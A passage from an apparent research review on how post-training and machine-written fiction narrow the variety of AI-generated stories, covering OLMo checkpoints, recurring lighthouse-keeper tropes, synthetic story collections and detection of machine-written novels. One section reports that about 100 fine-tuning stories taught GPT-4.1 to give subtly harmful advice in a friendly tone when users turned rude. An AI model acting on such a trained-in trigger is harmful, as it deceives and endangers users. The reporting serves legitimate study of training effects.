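A high index means that the details of a prompt push different models toward similar stories, not that all models write the same story whatever the prompt. If they did, stories on similar prompts would be just as close as stories on the same prompt, and the index would be near zero. This is good news for developers who want variety, because varied prompts lead to varied plots. Similarity between models on a shared prompt is also weak evidence of how similar their stories would be without one.

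Sedaghat Payam also tried to remove features that a prompt already determines, such as the point of view when the prompt specifies it. The index barely changed, to 0.406, but the procedure removed an average of only about two of 213 features per prompt, too few to change the result much. Its decisions about which features to remove matched the author's own judgement in only 62% of borderline cases. The study leaves out the human stories because the prompts derive from them, so it can't show whether a shared prompt would make two human writers' stories just as similar.

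Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues raised the same problem with *Artificial Hivemind*. Sedaghat Payam summarizes their question as whether the similarity that earlier studies found between models depends on the prompts and baselines researchers chose. The objection applies strongly to Xu and colleagues, who collected no human continuations. It applies partly to *StoryScope*, which has one human story per prompt and so can't measure how much two people would differ on the same premise. It applies least to *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, where two people answered each prompt and their stories were less similar than the models' stories.

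Counting endings in the Reddit retraining chain of Guo and colleagues would give cleaner survival ratios than any of these comparisons. This is because the first model in that chain learned from the human stories themselves, apart from its pretraining, and nobody had to reconstruct the prompts.

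## Which stage of training narrows a model's stories

Almost every machine story in *StoryScope* and similar comparisons came from assistants that had finished training, so those studies can't show which stage of training made the stories so alike. The remedy depends on the cause. More human writing in the training data should help if a model narrows because it learns from machine-written text. It would help less if the model narrows because preference training rewards conventional stories, and developers would then have to change what they reward.

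In practice the two causes overlap. The overlap is clearest in OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and a copy of the model (a checkpoint) after each stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers replaced older GPT answers in the supervised data with answers by GPT-4.1. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the preference data. In 125,000 pairs, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred answer and a version with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected one. In another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the preferred and rejected answers from the output of 23 open models. OLMo's post-training therefore consists largely of training on other models' output, but comparing the stages can still show where most of the variety is lost.

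### Four checkpoints continue the same stories

*Narrative Flattening* compares fiction from four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model: the base model, and the model after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and after reinforcement learning. The researchers used 3,023 human stories from *The New Yorker* (1945 to 2019), 230 that writers produced from prompts in workshops, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story after 40, 60, 80 and 90% of its sentences and had each checkpoint write five continuations from each cut, at a temperature of 1.2 and a top-p of 0.95. They compared these with the human author's continuation.

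To measure how a story moves between themes, they took the distance in meaning between neighbouring sentences as the size of a thematic jump. The score is

$$\text{unevenness} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the jump sizes}}{\text{average jump size}}$$

Five jumps of 1.0 give a score of 0, while four jumps of 0.9 followed by one of 1.4 give a score of 0.2, although the average jump is the same. A story that stays at the cousins' table for a page and then jumps back to a childhood quarrel should score higher than one that moves a little with every sentence.

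For the *New Yorker* stories, the results were:

| | Human | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of thematic movement | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Loss compared with human text | | 8% | 15% | 22% | 22% |
| Sentences with surprise, curiosity or conflict | 41% | 79% | 37% | 22% | 21% |
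| Emotionally neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 35% | 43% | 45% |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The final model's average jump is slightly larger than people's, but its jumps are more alike. When the researchers shuffled the sentences within each continuation, the human score fell by 0.023 and the final model's by only 0.005, so the final model had lost most of the human rhythm that depends on sentence order.

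The averages understate the change in the most uneven stories. The top 5% of human continuations score above 0.162. The final model's top 5% starts at 0.108, barely above the human average, so unevenness that is ordinary in *The New Yorker* has become rare in the model's output.

The base model's 8% loss is probably partly an effect of short continuations. It wrote 12 sentences on average where the human authors wrote 56, and its score was lowest near the end of a story. At the earliest cut, where it had the most room, it scored 0.106 against 0.107 for people. The supervised model then scored 0.098 and the preference-trained model 0.082, so about two thirds of the loss at that cut came with preference training. (The researchers did find almost no relation between length and the score overall.)

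The results for emotion are less clearly a case of narrowing. The base model expressed too much conflict, with 47% of its sentences showing anger, annoyance, disapproval or disgust, compared with 20% in human text. Post-training reduced this to 8%. The paper describes the final model as further from human writing than the base model on conflict, surprise and neutrality, but its figures support this only for neutral sentences, and only by a small margin. The supervised checkpoint came closest to human writing overall. Fear and sadness didn't fall below the human level, so the final model isn't simply more cheerful.

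The differences between sources shrank most in style. The final model continued an opening in nearly the same style whether it came from a literary magazine or a free website. The researchers measured style with a model that represents how a sentence is written apart from its subject, and compared collections on a scale where 0 means the same style. The largest distance between the three human sources was 0.61, but between the final model's continuations of those sources it was 0.01, a drop of more than 90%. The differences between sources in emotion shrank by 81% and those in thematic movement by 62%.

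That style is closer to the website's. After post-training, the model's style was about twice as far from the *New Yorker* authors' as the base model's had been, but nearer to the workshop writers'. So starting synthetic stories with openings from human-written literary fiction may do little to keep the collection's style literary if a post-trained model writes the rest.

Like the scores in the Reddit retraining chain, none of these shows whether a story judges its characters or resolves its plot.

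### The effect of the instructions

The base model received only the opening of the story, while the other three received it inside a chat format with instructions to continue it to its conclusion in the same style. A difference between the base model and the supervised one could therefore come from either the training or the instructions.

To separate the effect of the instructions from that of post-training, the researchers gave the base model the same instructions as plain text. On *New Yorker* stories, its thematic unevenness rose from 0.093 to 0.100, almost the human value of 0.101 in this matched sample, so the instructions can't explain the decline after post-training. The share of emotionally charged sentences fell from 79% to 69%, still far above the final model's 21%.

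The instructions alone cut variation in style from 3.0 times the human level to 0.7 times. Supervised fine-tuning then lowered it to 0.52 and preference training to 0.34. Most of the apparent drop at the supervised stage therefore came from the instructions, and the researchers say that this step mixes the effects of the instructions and the training. The instructions changed little on the other two sources. On StoryStar, variation in style was 1.45 times the human level after supervised fine-tuning and 0.31 times after preference training.

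The check leaves out the effect of the chat format, since the base model was not trained on one. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) tested that effect on five finished assistants. The same model usually wrote less varied stories when the request came in its chat format than when it continued a text. Some of the sameness of an assistant's fiction may therefore depend on how people use it, and a developer can avoid that part without retraining the model.

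In three other model families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3), emotion and thematic movement changed in the same direction between the base model and the assistant, though sometimes only slightly. Style changed less consistently, and Llama's became more varied on two of the three sources.

### Supervised or preference training

Other studies of OLMo models differ on which stage narrows stories most. Peeperkorn and colleagues had every checkpoint of two OLMo models write 50 stories for each of 53 Reddit prompts, each with at least 50 human stories. Supervised fine-tuning reduced how much of the range of human stories the models covered, preference training reduced it much more, and reinforcement learning had little further effect.

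Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, suggest that the answer depends on the data. They compared versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model that share a base model. The Think version learned to reason from examples by just two other models. The Instruct version started from the supervised Think checkpoint and then learned from a wider range of sources. A third group went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Each model gave 16 answers to every prompt, and the researchers scored how much the answers differed in meaning. The changes, as percentages of the base model's variety and averaged over 15 tasks, were:

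| Version | Supervised | Preference | Reinforcement | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | | 93% |

When the supervised examples came from two models, most of the variety was lost during supervised training, and preference training had little left to remove. With broader examples, preference training removed much more. Both versions ended up with a similar amount of variety, so broader examples changed when the loss happened more than how large it was.

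The Instruct version's smaller loss of variety at the supervised stage also partly reflects a recovery. It started from the Think checkpoint, which had already narrowed, and regained about 40% of the lost variety on a typical task. A narrowed model can therefore regain variety if its next training data are broad enough, even when those data are machine-written.

Only one of the 15 tasks was story writing, and it used the same Reddit prompts as the six-round retraining chain. The base model's 16 stories per prompt were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, compared with about 2.6 for both finished versions. An AI judge preferred the finished versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The versions trained with reinforcement learning alone, with no rewards for fiction, kept practically all the base model's variety, but the judge did not prefer their stories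 to the base model's.

Some of the base model's variety is presumably incoherence, as the judge's verdict suggests, so the fall from 6.9 to 2.6 overstates the loss of good stories. The Think version's vocabulary and phrasing on the story prompts became far more varied, while the meanings converged. Counting only distinct phrases would therefore suggest that post-training made the stories more diverse.

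Developers can recover some variety while sampling. Peeperkorn and colleagues combined each assistant with its base model:

$$\text{score}(x) = \gamma \log p_{\text{assistant}}(x) + (1-\gamma)\log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

Here $x$ is a possible next word, and they set $\gamma$ to 0.5. The stories became modestly more varied for four of five models, with no loss of quality on their automatic measure. To avoid nonsense, they first removed the words that the assistant's top-p setting of 0.95 excludes. If the assistant has made the unjudged burning of the letter so unlikely that this cutoff removes it, the base model can't bring it back.

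### The lighthouse keepers

A model's stories can narrow toward particular names, jobs and settings, rather than simply toward whatever is most common in human fiction. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo) five bare requests such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara and professions such as keeper, clockmaker and librarian. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2%, and more than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

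About 0.09% of the human Reddit stories from the six-round retraining chain mention a lighthouse. The models wrote about lighthouses nearly 600 times as often. Low-temperature sampling would make such a rare choice even rarer, so something in training must have made lighthouses likely.

Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source in OLMo 3's training data. The 11 words were rare in the pretraining text, and also in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, where the name Elias was about 900 times less frequent than in the generated stories. The post-training data contained 78,958 stories, of which 3,053 had any of the words. They also counted by stage:

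| Collection | Stories | With at least one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| Human stories on Reddit | 272,600 | at most 1.4% |
| Supervised data | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| Preference data | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning data | 3,408 | 10.9% |
| Stories the four models wrote | 20,000 | 88.3% |

(The Reddit figure is the sum of the counts for the separate words, so the true share can only be lower.)

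These counts support the fairly narrow conclusion that the favourite ingredients don't come from human fiction, are more concentrated in the data for the later stages, and appear far more often in the model's output than in any of its training data. A few thousand examples may therefore have a disproportionate influence on what a model writes by default.

The study doesn't show that preference training caused the exaggeration. Hamilton and Mimno sampled only the finished OLMo model, so they don't know how often its earlier checkpoints wrote about lighthouses. They also counted lighthouses only in the accepted answers in the preference data. If the rejected answers had just as many, the data would not have favoured lighthouses.

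They offer their explanation as a conjecture. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction, and some contain adult content. If developers train models to avoid copyrighted characters and sexual material, stories about lighthouse keepers might be the safest ones left. Testing this would require training a model with and without that pressure.

The lack of detail in the requests may also matter. Most people who ask a chatbot for fan fiction name the characters they want, so only a small part of the training stories may teach a model what to write when the user specifies nothing. Hamilton and Mimno found the lighthouse stories concentrated among generic fiction. They report similar behaviour with more complex prompts but leave it out of the study. A developer who supplies a detailed premise for every synthetic story would presumably get far fewer lighthouses, though not necessarily more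 open endings.

The rising percentages in the table are consistent with a habit passing from model to model. About three quarters of the post-training stories derive from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and much of the preference data comes from newer models. OLMo could have picked up the habit from earlier models and strengthened it. But the collections differ in story length and type of request as well as in who wrote them, and nobody has traced the lighthouse through an actual chain of models.

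### What post-training does to a chain

If post-training makes a rare form rarer, the loss per round depends on which checkpoint writes the stories for the next model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model writes a form at 95% of its share in the training data, that supervised fine-tuning keeps 80% of that, and that preference training keeps 60% of what is left. The survival ratio is then the product of the stages up to the checkpoint that does the writing:

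| Writer of the stories | Survival ratio | Model's output after five rounds of replacement | Training set in the long run, with 20% fresh human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.95 | 77% | 83% |
| Supervised checkpoint | 0.76 | 25% | 51% |
| Finished assistant | 0.46 | 2% | 31% |

The last two columns give the form's share as a percentage of its share in human fiction. With the same supply of human writing, the form loses a sixth of its share with one writer and more than two thirds with another.

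The calculation assumes that every round of post-training cuts variety by the same proportion. The results of Karouzos and colleagues give some reason to doubt that. Preference training removed only 4 points of variety from the model that supervised fine-tuning had already narrowed, and both versions ended near the same level. If post-training pushes every model toward roughly the same narrow output, most of the loss would happen in the first round.

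However, a particular form of story can disappear even when overall variety is stable. A model could keep producing the equivalent of 2.6 different stories per prompt while none of them ended unresolved. A judge that favors resolved endings would still make unresolved ones rarer each round.

The model that judges the stories could therefore matter as much as the model that writes them. In the experiment by Karouzos and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini preferred the finished models' stories almost every time. A developer who pooled stories from a base model and an assistant, then let such a judge pick the better of each pair, would keep fewer than 3% of the base model's stories and lose nearly all their extra variety before training the next model. This fits the earlier result on Reddit stories, where filtering out the least acceptable text worsened the loss of variety over successive rounds.

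The base model's stories are often poor, so the supervised checkpoint may be a better compromise than having the base model write everything. In *Narrative Flattening*, the supervised checkpoint came closest to human writers on emotion and kept more thematic and stylistic variation than the later checkpoints. It might lose this advantage if its supervised examples came from only one or two models.

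## Machine-written story collections now used in training

The effect of any narrowing depends on how many machine-written stories developers train on and how much human writing they include. Research projects document these amounts far better than companies do. Most of their collections make up a small part of the training text and go through only one round of generation and training, but even small collections can noticeably change a model.

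### Old novels with a new character

Besides the short documents about AIs facing hard choices, Tice and colleagues tested two collections of fiction. The first adds a friendly, dependable AI to 5,219 public-domain works. Huckleberry Finn, for example, has a happy and steadfast AI companion. This collection has about 881 million tokens, or 169,000 per work, the length of a long novel. The second has 28,872 new stories, averaging 12,000 tokens, about an entity that is named only by a special symbol and lives by a list of principles for a good AI. The stories are set in many places and periods, and this virtuous character is often not the protagonist.

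The fiction went into midtraining, a short stage between general pretraining and post-training that covers the last 50 billion tokens in this project. During this stage, the developers raise the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) again after it has fallen and let the model read passages eight times as long. The 881 million tokens make up about 1.8% of midtraining, and the new stories about 0.7%.

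Text can have a large effect this late. When Tice and colleagues spread 5.5 billion tokens of documents about well-behaved AIs across the whole of base training, the model chose the harmful option in test scenarios 9% of the time, down from 45%. With only 500 million tokens, all in midtraining, it did so 6% of the time. (The order reversed after post-training, when the model that had seen such documents throughout did better.)

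Both collections of fiction worked much less well than the plain documents. For this comparison, most other text about AI was removed from the training data, which on its own brought the rate of harmful choices down to 31%. Adding the plain documents in midtraining cut it to 2%. The new stories did help when the prompt identified the model as the entity from the stories.

One reason may be that the plain documents resemble the test questions. Another is that fiction uses many of its tokens on scenery, plot and other characters, leaving few for how the AI behaves. Developers who take the second explanation seriously have a reason to cut whatever doesn't teach the lesson, such as an unresolved subplot.

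Rewriting old novels at least keeps human plots in the data, including odd and unhappy ones that a model would rarely invent, but it doesn't necessarily keep their ambiguity. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong, with no one to tell him otherwise. A rewrite that adds a wise companion might lose this ambiguity, because the companion could tell him he is doing right. The retelling experiments suggest that models preserve a plot when they have little freedom to change it, but nobody seems to have compared these 5,219 versions with the originals.

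The novels are also old. Many models have presumably read them already, so the rewritten versions contain human writing but little fresh human text.

The rewritten novels make up 1.8% of midtraining text, so even if they contained no open endings, the share of open endings in that text would fall by at most 1.8%. But a model probably learns how to write stories mainly from stories, and the novels' share of the fiction could be much larger. If, to use a made-up figure, a billion of the other midtraining tokens were fiction, the rewritten novels would make up almost half of the fiction in that stage. If they had half as many open endings as the rest, the share of open endings in midtraining fiction would fall by about 23%.

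A related method adds judgements to human text. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, had a model insert first-person reflections into about 10% of their pretraining documents. Each reflection relates the preceding passage to a written list of values. The reflections average 53 tokens and add 0.55% to the training text, and the original documents stay complete.

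This is web text rather than a story collection, but it contains some fiction, and the choice of documents to annotate could affect darker stories most. Minder and colleagues annotated every document that a safety classifier rated as harmful, plus an equal volume of harmless text, about 6% of the harmless total. A moral comment would therefore interrupt every violent story that the classifier rated as harmful. The story of the woman who burns her father's letter would probably get no comment, because it contains nothing that a safety classifier is meant to detect.

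### Small sets of very similar stories

*Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned two finished assistants, GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.6, on stories averaging 500 to 1,000 words. In nearly all the stories, one person asks another for help or advice. A model first wrote the dialogue, then added narration around it. The researchers don't claim the stories resemble ordinary fiction, since they are very short and have no clear plot.

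One experiment used 6,000 stories based on 140 everyday situations, such as planning a trip, or roughly 43 stories per situation. In 100 of the stories, the person asking for advice insults the helper, who then gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. After training on the collection once, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude, and never when the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the rude conversations. The stories contained no AIs, so the assistant had learned this behavior from human characters.

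The assistant also picked up attitudes that no character voiced. In 4,000 other stories, the helper always gave good advice, but their body language hinted that they liked or disliked working on spreadsheets. Given a choice between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone, Kimi K2.6 chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after stories where the helper seemed to like spreadsheets, 43% after neutral stories, and 16% after stories where the helper seemed to dislike them.

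Assistants learned most from characters who resembled them. When helpful characters in the training stories had one verbal quirk and dismissive characters had another, the assistant used the helpful characters' quirk in about half of the test conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about a tenth.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on stories in which some characters argued for putting future generations first and others for helping people alive today. When the model then had to choose between charities, it picked the one for future generations 69% of the time, up from 16% before training. Its answers to open questions hardly changed. Including both sides in the stories evidently doesn't guarantee that a model's choices will stay the same.

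All these tests measure how an assistant behaves in conversation, so extending the results to fiction is an inference that *Story Imprinting* doesn't test. If 100 stories can teach an assistant a habit, a few thousand that share a type of character or ending could plausibly change how a model tells stories when a user asks for nothing in particular. The lighthouse keepers that Hamilton and Mimno found are a possible example, since the favourite words appeared in about 3,000 post-training stories but dominated what the models wrote. A narrow collection could therefore have far more influence than its share of the tokens suggests.

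There are two reasons for caution. First, the fine-tuning sets contained only these stories. When other text was mixed in, models still learned simple habits, but the characters' quirks transferred much more weakly to a base model trained on a mixture closer to real pretraining data. Second, a habit with a clear trigger, such as an insult, is easier to learn than a general preference for tidy plots.

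The effect could also help rare forms. If a hundred stories can teach a model something new, a hundred good stories in which choices go unjudged might do more to preserve that form than one would expect from so few.

### Training that widens variety

Synthetic text can also make a model's stories more varied, as it did in *CreativeInstruct*, but the result depends on where the text comes from. The researchers produced 12,000 training samples, three for each of 4,000 writing prompts, by switching between the base and assistant versions of the same model. The assistant wrote the punctuation and the words that were easy to predict, while the base model wrote most of the words where many continuations were possible. The researchers put special markers around the base model's passages and trained the assistant on the marked texts. Afterwards, the assistant inserted the markers itself when it wrote.

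To measure variety of plot, another model treats each story as a graph of characters, places and events, with links for who did what and in which order. It then estimates how different two stories are:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{\text{fewest edits that turn one graph into the other}}{\text{size of the larger graph}}$$

If the larger graph has 24 nodes and links and it takes 12 edits to get from one story to the other, the distance is 0.5. The measure is sensitive to the order of events, so it should detect non-chronological plots. The distance would be small between a story in which a woman burns the letter and regrets it and one in which she burns it without comment, because the two graphs differ by little more than one event.

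The average distances between stories on the same prompt were:

| Model | Assistant before training | Trained without markers | Trained with markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.366 | 0.523 | 0.545 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.442 | 0.456 | 0.523 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.416 | 0.396 | 0.483 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.453 | 0.475 | 0.498 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.466 | 0.376 | 0.478 |

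Llama's stories became about 49% more varied by this measure, but the largest Qwen3 model gained only about 3%. The middle column is closer to ordinary training on synthetic text, and there both of the larger models lost variety. (The Qwen3 model may be a special case. It has no public base model, so the researchers gave it text from Qwen2.5.)

A human evaluation only partly supported the result. Three people compared sets of five-sentence stories for 50 topics. They found the trained Llama model's stories more creative 70% of the time and more diverse 57% of the time, but with so few comparisons, the diversity result could easily be chance.

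The extra variety came from the base model, which learned it from human text. *CreativeInstruct* therefore shows that a developer can recover some of the variety that post-training removed, but it gives no reason to think that synthetic stories can supply forms the base model never learned.

In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) combined training on human books with a reward for variety. They first trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion) on 18 million tokens of novels and stories from BookCorpus and Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books. They then added back 60% of the difference between each original assistant and its base model so that the models could follow instructions again.

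In the second phase, the model wrote ten stories for each of 3,000 Reddit prompts and received a reward for each story. Most rewards score one story at a time, but part of this one depends on the other nine. Another model sorts the ten stories by genre, style and tone, and a story scores higher the closer its category comes to an equal share:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{gap between the category's count and the nearest ideal count}}{\text{largest possible gap}}$$

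There are three tones, so the ideal count for each among ten stories is three or four, and the largest possible gap between a tone's actual and ideal count is six. If eight stories are somber, one is humorous and one is neutral, each somber story scores 0.33 and each of the others 0.67. Names that recur across the ten stories also lower the reward. A story receives the variety reward only if it passes at least two of three checks: it follows the prompt, leaves out comments about the task, and is complete.

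For Llama, they also tested each phase alone:

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Categories covered by ten stories | Distance in meaning | Complete stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 45% | 0.125 | 73% |
| Books only | 56% | 0.174 | 11% |
| Rewards only | 48% | 0.167 | 99% |
| Books, then rewards | 67% | 0.226 | 98% |
| Human stories | not measured | 0.297 | not measured |

The first column averages genre, tone and style. By genre alone, ten stories from the original assistant covered about two of nine categories, and ten from the model after both phases covered between three and four. Human books increased variety more than the rewards did, although the model rarely finished a story before it was trained with the rewards. Three readers also rated sets of five stories for diversity, giving the full method 3.9 out of 5 and two competing training methods 2.8 and 3.0.

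The reward favors equal shares regardless of what people write. If one human story in twenty were humorous, the method would still push the model toward one in three. A rare form would then have a survival ratio well above 1, whereas the usual problem is a ratio below 1.

But the reward protects only the categories on its list, which include neither endings nor moral framing. The completeness check might also penalize open endings, because a story would lose a third of its quality score if the judging model mistook an unresolved ending for an unfinished story. Such a story could still earn the reward for variety, so the pressure against open endings would be moderate, but it would continue throughout training.

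### How many rounds these collections go through

Under the definitions used for the theory, almost all these projects amount to a single round:

| Project | Machine-written text | Other training text | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels with an AI character | 881 million tokens, 1.8% of midtraining | About 550 billion tokens, mostly from the web | One round, added to existing text |
| Reflections in web documents | 2.7 billion tokens, 0.55% of pretraining | 500 billion tokens, including the annotated documents | One round, added to existing text |
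| Stories about helpers | 4,000 to 8,000 stories | None during fine-tuning | One round |
| Texts with creativity markers | 12,000 texts | None during fine-tuning | One round |
| Stories with a reward for variety | Ten new stories per prompt | 18 million tokens of books in the first phase | Replacement, in many small steps |

The last project is an unusual case of replacement. During reinforcement learning, the model writes stories and learns from their scores, which changes it slightly before it writes the next batch. It doesn't train on the earlier stories again. The theory predicts narrowing when a model keeps learning from its own output under a score that favours typical stories, but here the score favours whatever is scarce, and variety rose. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model also limits drift.

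Counting one round per project can understate how many times the text has passed through a model. Tice and colleagues used six models to write their plain documents. Two were OLMo 3 models, and GPT-4.1 had written much of the supervised data used to train OLMo 3. The documents from those two models therefore reflect at least two rounds of machine writing, though the researchers ran only one.

Machine-written collections that were each generated in a single round can accumulate in training data once they are public. Tice and colleagues published about 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents, and Russell and colleagues published the 51,336 machine stories from their comparison with human fiction. Anyone can add these to a new training set alongside older human text. If most of the added stories lack rare forms, those forms would slowly become a smaller share of the training data.

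### Whether new fiction is still human

Fresh human text slows this loss in every version of the theory, so it matters whether developers can still find it. Newly published fiction used to be an obvious source, but Russell and colleagues cite a sample of 14,000 self-published novels on Amazon in which Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text, flagged nearly 20% as largely machine-written. That share was 41% higher than a year earlier, which would put the earlier share at about 14%.

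Traditional publishers select and edit their books, but that doesn't guarantee that a person wrote them. In March 2026, Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* after claims that a machine had written about 78% of it.

Detectors make mistakes, and the accuracy of trained detectors depends heavily on their training data. The programs that Russell and colleagues trained on raw text were nearly perfect, but only on new stories by the same five models. Binoculars, a detector that needs no training examples, reached a macro-F1 of 55.9% on those stories, while calling every story machine-written would have scored about 45%. Machine-written text is also harder for the trained programs to detect when a novelist uses a different model or edits heavily. Russell and colleagues also cite a finding that fine-tuning a model to imitate human style cut the detection rate on creative writing from 97%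 to 3%.

The effect of such mistakes on the 20% figure is easy to calculate for assumed error rates, though these aren't measurements of Pangram. Suppose that the detector flags exactly 20% of novels and a developer discards those:

| Machine novels it catches | Human novels it wrongly flags | True share of machine novels | Machine novels among those kept | Human novels among those discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
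| 95% | 1% | 20% | 1% | 4% |
| 95% | 5% | 17% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 1% | 39% | 24% | 3% |

A developer loses some good data when human novels are wrongly flagged as machine-written. Missing machine-written novels does more harm, because the developer then counts them as human. In the earlier example, with 20% fresh human text and a survival ratio of 0.5, a form settled at 33% of its human share. If 24% of the supposedly human novels are machine-written and contain the form as rarely as the newest model's stories do, it settles at about 26%.

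Detection also depends more on prose than on plot. If an author plans a novel in detail and a model writes the sentences, a detector would probably classify the book as machine-written even though its plot is human. If a model supplies the plot and a person writes every sentence, a detector based on style would pass the book, but it is a worse source of rare endings and broken chronology than the first. Detectors based on narrative features could in principle catch the second book, but they would also be more likely to reject conventional human novels.

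If the sample is representative and the detector works reasonably well, people therefore still write most new fiction, but developers can no longer assume that a person wrote any particular new book. They can be much surer about books that predate language models. To get human-written examples of forms that writers have invented since, developers would need authors who can show how they wrote their books.
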